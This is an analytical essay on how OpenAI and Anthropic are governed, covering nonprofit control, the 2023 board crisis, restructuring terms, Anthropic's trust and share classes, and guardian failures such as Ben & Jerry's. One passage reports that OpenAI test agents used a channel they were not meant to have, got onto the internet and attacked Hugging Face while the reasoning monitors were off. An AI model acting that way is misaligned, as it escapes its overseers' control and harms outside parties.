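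Shareholders don't fill this gap. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, but Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else. This is mostly because securities law requires companies to warn the people who might buy their shares.

A company's reputation may matter more, though it's hard to tell when it does. In September 2026 Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year, saying it would be an "ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the listing date had already been 2027 for months, and that earlier accounts had attributed the delay to the company's valuation and readiness.

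Self-interest looks stronger as a safeguard against the very worst outcomes. An AI that destroyed humanity would kill the people who built it, whereas tobacco executives could make money while other people got cancer. This gives AI developers a good reason to be careful, which the earlier calculation about a company that can lose only $500 billion leaves out. But it hasn't persuaded them to stop. Amodei runs Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

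### Joining the race to make it safer

Anthropic justifies building something so dangerous by arguing that having a careful company at the frontier is better than having none. Its founders told prospective shareholders in a letter that the aim is to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Ortutay adds that Anthropic presents even its stock-market listing as a step towards reducing the risks.

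Proponents assume that other companies will build AGI anyway. They argue that a careful company that keeps up can study the dangers in the strongest models, set standards that its rivals come under pressure to copy, and get governments to listen. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its Charter, which says that to deal with AGI's impact on society, the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

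The obvious objection is that a careful company is still another competitor. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and whichever wins brings a 20% chance of disaster. A careful fifth company joins, with the same chance of winning as the others but only a 10% chance of disaster if it does. If the others carry on as before, the overall chance of disaster falls to 18%. If the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 23%, the overall chance rises to 20.4%. The newcomer does more harm than good if it raises its rivals' risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. If they copy its precautions, it could do far more good than its own chance of winning suggests. Nobody knows how much a careful company would hurry its rivals or how far they would copy its precautions.

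There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other, but not all of it is encouraging. In his May 2025 letter, Altman defended OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation partly by calling it the standard structure for other AGI companies, such as Anthropic. OpenAI was giving up a stricter arrangement, so the example of a safety-minded rival helped justify loosening its structure.

Careful companies haven't slowed the race by themselves. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone. Mowshowitz says Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, where it says it will admit outside evaluators but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This is consistent with its argument for taking part, since it would lose its place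 at the frontier if it slowed down alone. It also means that rivals' choices largely determine how fast even a careful company goes. An Anthropic researcher who didn't accept this quit with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

A company's commercial interests can also undermine its advice to governments. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* reports that rivals and White House officials have dismissed Anthropic's warnings as a strategy for slowing its competitors. President Trump did sign an order that allows the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, but Insurance Business calls this a modest step, well short of the coordination Anthropic says is necessary. The accusation against Anthropic may be unfair, but a charity with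 nothing to sell would be less exposed to it. However, a charity would have had no frontier models of its own to draw on.

### Governments and nonprofits

Governments could afford to build AGI, but they might want it for things that many citizens would oppose. For example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

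A private company owned the models, so someone outside the government could refuse and then go to court. If the Department of War had built them itself, objectors on its staff could have done little except resign or leak, and secrecy would have made even that difficult. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

On the other hand, voters did not elect Amodei to decide which weapons the army may have, and a different company might have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. One dispute with a defence department is also weak evidence about civilian projects. CERN, the European physics laboratory, belongs to a group of governments, publishes its research and makes no weapons. A similar body could in principle build AGI, though governments would have to spend far more on it than CERN's budget of less than $2 billion a year.

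A nonprofit wouldn't have an army's aims, but it would struggle to raise the money, and its directors might answer only to a state attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers say that if OpenAI doesn't become more commercial, the realistic alternative is that AGI will belong to companies with no charitable mission, and they name Musk's xAI, Meta and Google as competitors. They may be right about who would win, but this argument is about who should build AGI and doesn't settle how much a government should restrict the builder.

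### Would profit favour narrow tools?

An older argument for commercial control was that the profit motive would lead companies away from AGI. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that customers want particular jobs done and a collection of specialised AI services could do them without an open-ended agent. On this view, investors who wanted quick returns would make OpenAI safer by pushing it towards modest, saleable products. This was at least plausible in 2019, when OpenAI said it was focusing on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI.

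Short-term profit now favours general systems, roughly the opposite of what the argument predicted. OpenAI did turn to products, but its great success, ChatGPT, is a general one. By May 2025, more than 500 million people were using it for everything from school work to medical questions. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, over 12 times as much as a year earlier, and the customers it presents to investors include an insurer, a consulting firm and a drug company. A general-purpose agent can work for all three, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many more buyers than a narrow tool would have.

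Serving customers may still slow research down somewhat. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI couldn't supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use of it, and computers that are serving customers can't train the next model. But customers' money pays for more computers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to use AI to automate AI research.

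## How OpenAI's nonprofit control worked in practice

OpenAI's history is the best evidence so far on whether a nonprofit can restrain a company that is building AGI. Since OpenAI took on investors in 2019, its nonprofit board has fired the chief executive and had to take him back. OpenAI has also tried to end the nonprofit's control, but had to leave part of it in place.

### Five days in November 2023

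On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The directors were entitled to do this under OpenAI's bylaws, which let a majority of them remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Altman learned of his removal on a video call five to ten minutes before it took effect, and Microsoft also had little notice.

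Opposition to the decision began the same day, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three senior researchers resigned. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, intended to rehire Altman, and the board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to discuss a possible merger with OpenAI.

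On 20 November, Microsoft announced jobs for Altman and Brockman on a new research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped lead the move against Altman as a director three days earlier. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

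The board legally controlled the company, its name and its models, but it couldn't make anyone stay and build the next model. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have governed a company of about 25 people, while Altman continued much the same work at Microsoft, which had no charter that took priority over profit. The board could therefore have won the legal fight and still made things worse by its own standards.

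The directors also argued their case badly. According to press reports in 2026, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents accusing Altman of misleading executives and directors, including about safety. But employees deciding whether to sign the letter had seen only the board's one vague phrase. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a detailed public explanation six months later. By then a law firm working for the new board had concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he had rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report of the investigation.

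### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to guard the mission, announced a plan to give up control of the company. The business would become a public benefit corporation that ran itself, and the nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and pay for charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

State officials stopped this. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation.

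OpenAI reversed course in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings credits "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its board had made the decision after serious deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Both accounts could be true, but the attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court.

In October 2025, the two offices agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 commitments. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the resulting structure with the old one and with the first plan.

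| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company through its board | Only a minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and can halt releases |
| If mission and profit conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
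| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all returns above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | Only through its other powers |

### Who appoints and removes directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors through special Class N shares. These shares are separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms and also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission or sells itself.

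Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, removing a director it supports takes about 90% of the other shares. If the Foundation sold its stake to pay for grants, two-thirds of the shares would be enough. It would still choose the replacement, but it would find it harder to protect a director who had annoyed investors.

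The Foundation's directors can also give up the Class N shares. They must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change.

A bigger weakness is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. When the deal closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The other directors therefore supervise themselves. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to the Foundation and the company, but training won't make a director eager to overrule a decision they made in the other role.

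OpenAI promised that within a year it would have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026, but OpenAI still names Kolter as the only director who serves on no other OpenAI board, so it's unclear whether Christiano fills the second position.

### Where the mission comes first

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, while those of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the danger of a release against the revenue it would bring in. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require precautions or halt a release, even if the release is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

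The terms published by the two attorneys general don't define "safety and security", except to say that it includes the safety committee's decisions. The category clearly covers holding back a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but probably not setting that model's price. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company might save money by opposing a law that would make its models safer. Under the old structure, the mission also came before profit in decisions about pricing and lobbying.

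The terms also require the company to adopt the Charter, including its promise to help a careful rival. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it doesn't legally bind the company.

Still, these terms are easier to enforce than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duties, because the attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the company must publish an annual report on its mission.

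### The end of the profit cap

The restructuring replaced the nonprofit's claim on returns above the caps with ordinary shares. The table shows roughly what the nonprofit gave up, using Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion for all the caps combined. It leaves out the nonprofit's small original stake, its new warrant and any later dilution of its shares.

| Total eventually paid to OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
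|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI pays its owners less than about $368 billion in total, and worse if it pays more. If Levine's figure is too low and the caps came to $500 billion, the break-even point would be about $676 billion. In either case, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the largest gains.

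In return, the Foundation got shares that are valuable even if AGI falls short of expectations, and that it can sell to start spending sooner. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the board assess the terms. California agreed not to object, provided that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI hasn't said how many, so outsiders can't work out how much of the lost claim the warrant restores. Not For Private Gain also worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be able to say no.

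### The safety committee's first year

The best public evidence that the committee has any effect is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company hadn't resisted. He didn't name the models or say how long the delays were, so it's hard to tell whether they cost OpenAI much money or only held models up for a few days.

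The committee faced a harder challenge that summer when, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

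The power to halt releases couldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can't act on problems it doesn't hear about. Nobody has said publicly whether it knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The company paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

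The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. The Foundation could probably fix this. Under the California terms, the company must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Either the board hasn't asked for much help or OpenAI hasn't disclosed it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

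Not For Private Gain checked all 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three, and for eight it could only presume compliance. The same month, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it did what the situation required, and he said outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. So far OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders judge the committee.

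### The Musk verdict

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued over its turn to profit, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from its board. OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was really trying to help his own AI company.

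On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) notes that the time limit was three years and that the jury didn't rule on the merits. The jury also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

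OpenAI won, and the verdict shows how hard it is to challenge gradual change in court, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises. If a charity sells its hospital, donors know when to sue. But OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, and someone who waits to see where such changes lead may sue too late.

At the trial, Brockman said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, roughly as much as the nonprofit would reportedly have received under the first restructuring plan.

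Another dispute in 2026 was over OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filings, which news reports had pointed out. The change probably matters less than it sounds, because the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain quoted in April 2025, already lacked the word. It was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including safe development. The limits on the safety rule and the committee's lack of staff seem much more important than this change.

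### Going public

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). According to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026), by December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime.

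EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual structure. Two of its members, Bracy and Orson Aguilar, explained why in a July Fortune article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). They say the SEC should pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company discloses those risks. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

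In the appeal, campaigners who want a stronger nonprofit warn investors that it is already strong enough to cost them money. If OpenAI tells investors that the Foundation may sacrifice profit for safety, investors will find it harder to complain when the Foundation does so. If OpenAI tells them not to worry about this, the attorneys general may ask why. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights will survive the listing.

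### $167 billion in assets

The Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. That makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

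The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. This is about 0.025% of its year-end assets, but the comparison is a little unfair because it started the year with only $14 million and received its new shares in late October. It also can't pay a medical researcher in shares of a private company, so it has to find buyers for the shares first.

Grants grew quickly in 2026. The Foundation approved $1 billion over about eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a December report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation is not legally a private foundation. If it were, it would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has promised for health and for protecting society against AI's risks. That would be oddly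 slow, given that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

### Did nonprofit control work?

On a pessimistic reading, nonprofit control gave way whenever it became expensive. The board dismissed Altman but couldn't keep him out. Thirteen months later, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and in the final deal the nonprofit lost its claim on the largest gains and its general power to put the mission first. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is now weak evidence against this, since it covers only two delays of unknown length.

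On an optimistic reading, OpenAI would have faced much less resistance if it had been an ordinary company from the start. Attorneys general could intervene because a charity controlled the business. As a result, the nonprofit kept the power to choose directors and stop releases, and its stake came to $130 billion instead of the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025. Some of that increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's share also grew, from somewhere between 9% and 19% to 26%.

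Both readings are partly right. The nonprofit board was weak against people who could leave and take the company's value with them. The law was more effective when officials with no shares in OpenAI enforced it. This suggests that a nonprofit can restrain an AI company better if someone outside the company has the power and patience to sue. It also means the arrangement depends on who holds office in two states.

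One company's history isn't enough to distinguish the effects of nonprofit control from those of a particular board's mistakes. If the directors had published their evidence in November 2023, more employees might have supported them. If the staff had owned no shares, or Microsoft hadn't been ready to hire them, their threat to leave might have been weaker. A nonprofit with its own computers and enough money to pay researchers well might also have withstood the pressure, though OpenAI never managed to raise that much as a charity.

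Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved with ordinary owners. Managers may drop risky plans because they expect the board to reject them, which would leave almost no public trace. But they may also conclude from the events of 2023 that the board can't risk refusing them. The clearest test would be whether the safety committee held back a profitable model for months while rivals sold theirs, and there is no public record of that happening at OpenAI.

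## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its investors

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set it up as a company that could sell shares to investors. It has never had a nonprofit owner, but the founders later added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose most of its directors. Anthropic chose to have people who can overrule its investors, while OpenAI has them because it began as a charity. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders most of the votes.

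### The trust as its lawyers described it

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust holds special Class T shares that let its five trustees elect some of the company's directors. They could elect one of the five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic picked the original trustees, and says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

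Anthropic's trust exists to see that the company combines making money with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, whereas most private trusts exist for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. According to the lawyers, the company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected their duties, stockholders would therefore be the people with the clearest right to sue, while OpenAI's nonprofit answers to state attorneys general.

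A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision the lawyers called a "failsafe". The required majority would increase over time, partly because Anthropic would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

The trust eventually gained the right to choose four of the seven directors, but it didn't always use it. A LessWrong writer, loops (2026), worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director as of early October. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors. Dario Amodei could normally break a tie, so for about five months the trust's directors would have lost a vote if the other three had all opposed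 them. There is no public sign that the board split like this, but the trustees could have prevented the problem by filling the empty seat.

### What each share controls

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, the day American regulators cleared the offering, and expected trading to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed on 20 November, the company reported selling 1.127 billion shares, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers got Class A shares, one of five classes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to describe the offering to investors, and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

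| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
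| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders have to act as a group. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors can decide a vote only when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three founders left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes.

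They could do that with very little of the company's stock. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, judging by Lichtenberg's figure that 846.8 million are about 5% of the company. After the founders give away those shares, two of them would together own around 0.6% of the company. Investors usually dislike this gap between votes and ownership because the people in charge lose little when the share price falls. For someone who worries about the profit motive, the gap is closer to an advantage, although each founder would still have about $4 billion at stake.

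The trust and the founders can each block some of the other's actions. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to a company's charter generally needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so either the trust's directors, who are the board majority, or the founders, who hold most of the votes, could stop one. The trust's directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board once dismissed Altman. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that under Anthropic's filing, the trustees themselves have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose. The newsletter also notes that the trust and the founders now elect every director between them. Investors have therefore lost the seat they had before the listing.

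Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic says in its filing that the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. A former central banker may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is evading questions, but would need help to judge whether a new model has hidden objectives.

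### Who can overrule the trust now

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' part of that power presumably comes from their Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues.

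It is less clear what happened to the stockholders' old power to change the trust. Even before the listing, loops found no clause in the company's charter, as amended in September, that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

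If the old power to overrule the trust survived the listing, outside investors probably can't use it by themselves. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders usually won't be able to change the result of a stockholder vote. If the Class F votes count towards the required majority, nobody can reach it without the founders. Investors could overrule the trust on their own only if the rules count Class A shares separately or leave out the founders' special share. Most likely, the power has moved from investors to the founders and their staff.

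The trust chooses most of the board that supervises Anthropic's managers, but two of those managers, the chief executive and the president, are among the seven founders who would help decide whether to overrule the trust. Founders and employees also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The employees there had to threaten to resign, which Anthropic's employees may not need to do because they can apparently vote. Many of them own shares, so they have some of the same reasons as investors to dislike an expensive decision. But they may also care more about safety than an outside investor does, since many joined because of the mission. It would also be risky to leave trustees who choose their own successors with no check at all.

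### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

A mission guardian is a person or body with the power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and has to keep founders and staff happy. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry that guardians will also do too much. A company can reward managers for profit, but nobody can measure benefit to society well enough to reward guardians for producing it. Investors also can't replace guardians who choose their own successors. Little except the guardians' own judgment then stops them from harming investors while also setting back the mission, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

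Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

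In July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Opponents boycotted both companies, and American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds, according to Fortune (2026). An activist investor got involved, and several lawsuits followed. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

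In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had said that these sales were inconsistent with the company's mission, but their attempt to end the sales made them harder to stop. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, which put investors at risk and after which many of its most safety-minded researchers left.

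The Ben & Jerry's story is good evidence that guardians can fail badly, but it's less clear why they failed. The directors could make an announcement that enraged people, but Unilever controlled enough of the business to undo the decision. If the directors had controlled the licence completely, they would have hurt investors and achieved their aim. The same facts could therefore support giving guardians more power. The investors' losses are also hard to measure, because Unilever's shares fell sharply in January 2022 over its pursuit of GSK's consumer health business, which had nothing to do with Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

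### Should anyone be able to remove a guardian?

Fried and Reiter call the stockholders' power to remove Anthropic's trustees a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like the other two. If investors can dismiss the trustees, they can limit the damage the trustees do, and trustees who know this have a reason to avoid expensive gestures. But Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's founders got their special share. If only founders and staff can now remove the trustees, this power protects investors much less than Fried and Reiter supposed.

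AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, since they could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Such a trust may work well until safety becomes very expensive.

Anthropic's trust would be weakest if AGI turned out to be as important as the company's founders expect. Suppose that overruling the trust would cost the company's owners $50 billion in bad publicity, lost customers and departing staff. The trust's directors could then insist on any precaution that cost less than $50 billion. At Anthropic's offering price, which valued it at roughly $1.4 trillion, that is about 3.5% of the company's value and would probably cover extra testing or a short delay. If AGI made the company worth $20 trillion, $50 billion would be only 0.25% of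 its value, and even a short delay might cost more.

Fried and Reiter could rightly answer that the most expensive decisions are also the ones where a guardian's mistake does the most harm. But investors judge a mistake by what it costs them, so they have a reason to overrule a guardian who is right to block a release that might harm people outside the company. Fried and Reiter's case for a kill switch is strongest as advice to someone buying shares. They accept much of this criticism, writing that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, that AI could threaten humanity in a way ice cream can't, and that they don't know whether removing investors' power over OpenAI's guardians is good for society.

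The record so far is weak evidence, because Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have both outside investors and guardians of a mission that may conflict with making money. The two whose investors couldn't remove the guardians had crises, while Anthropic, whose investors could remove them through a "kill switch", didn't. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia are excluded because they have owners with a mission but no outside investors to overrule. Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that their controlling owners' missions fit well with making money.

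But the Ben & Jerry's arrangement also looked fine for two decades, and Anthropic's trust is only about three years old. Even without a kill switch, an arrangement with a 5% chance of a crisis each year would have an 86% chance of avoiding one for three years. Anthropic's trust may also have avoided a crisis because it has never asked the company to give up much.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

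On the first page of its filing, Anthropic reminds investors of its duties as a public benefit corporation, calls its structure "novel" and explains that the trust chooses most directors. Investors therefore know that the board may sometimes give up profit for the mission, but they don't know how much or how often.

Anthropic put the 846.8 million shares mentioned earlier into its own Public Benefit Fund, which reduced the other owners' claim on the company by about 5%. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. They are Class N shares, so the fund gets money from them but no votes. By comparison, OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26% of OpenAI and can choose its directors.

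Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Anthropic does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so this is a complaint about emphasis, but emphasis could matter later. If the board held back a profitable model for six months, investors who thought they were buying a normal software company might feel misled. A blunt warning beforehand would leave them little cause for surprise. If Anthropic really expects to make such sacrifices, it has a good reason to describe them plainly before it sells the shares, but it also has a good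 reason not to dwell on them, because it is trying to sell $93.5 billion worth.

### Who controls Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders control Anthropic's largest American competitors, apart from OpenAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. None of the three companies has a separate body that chooses most of its directors, as Anthropic's trust does.

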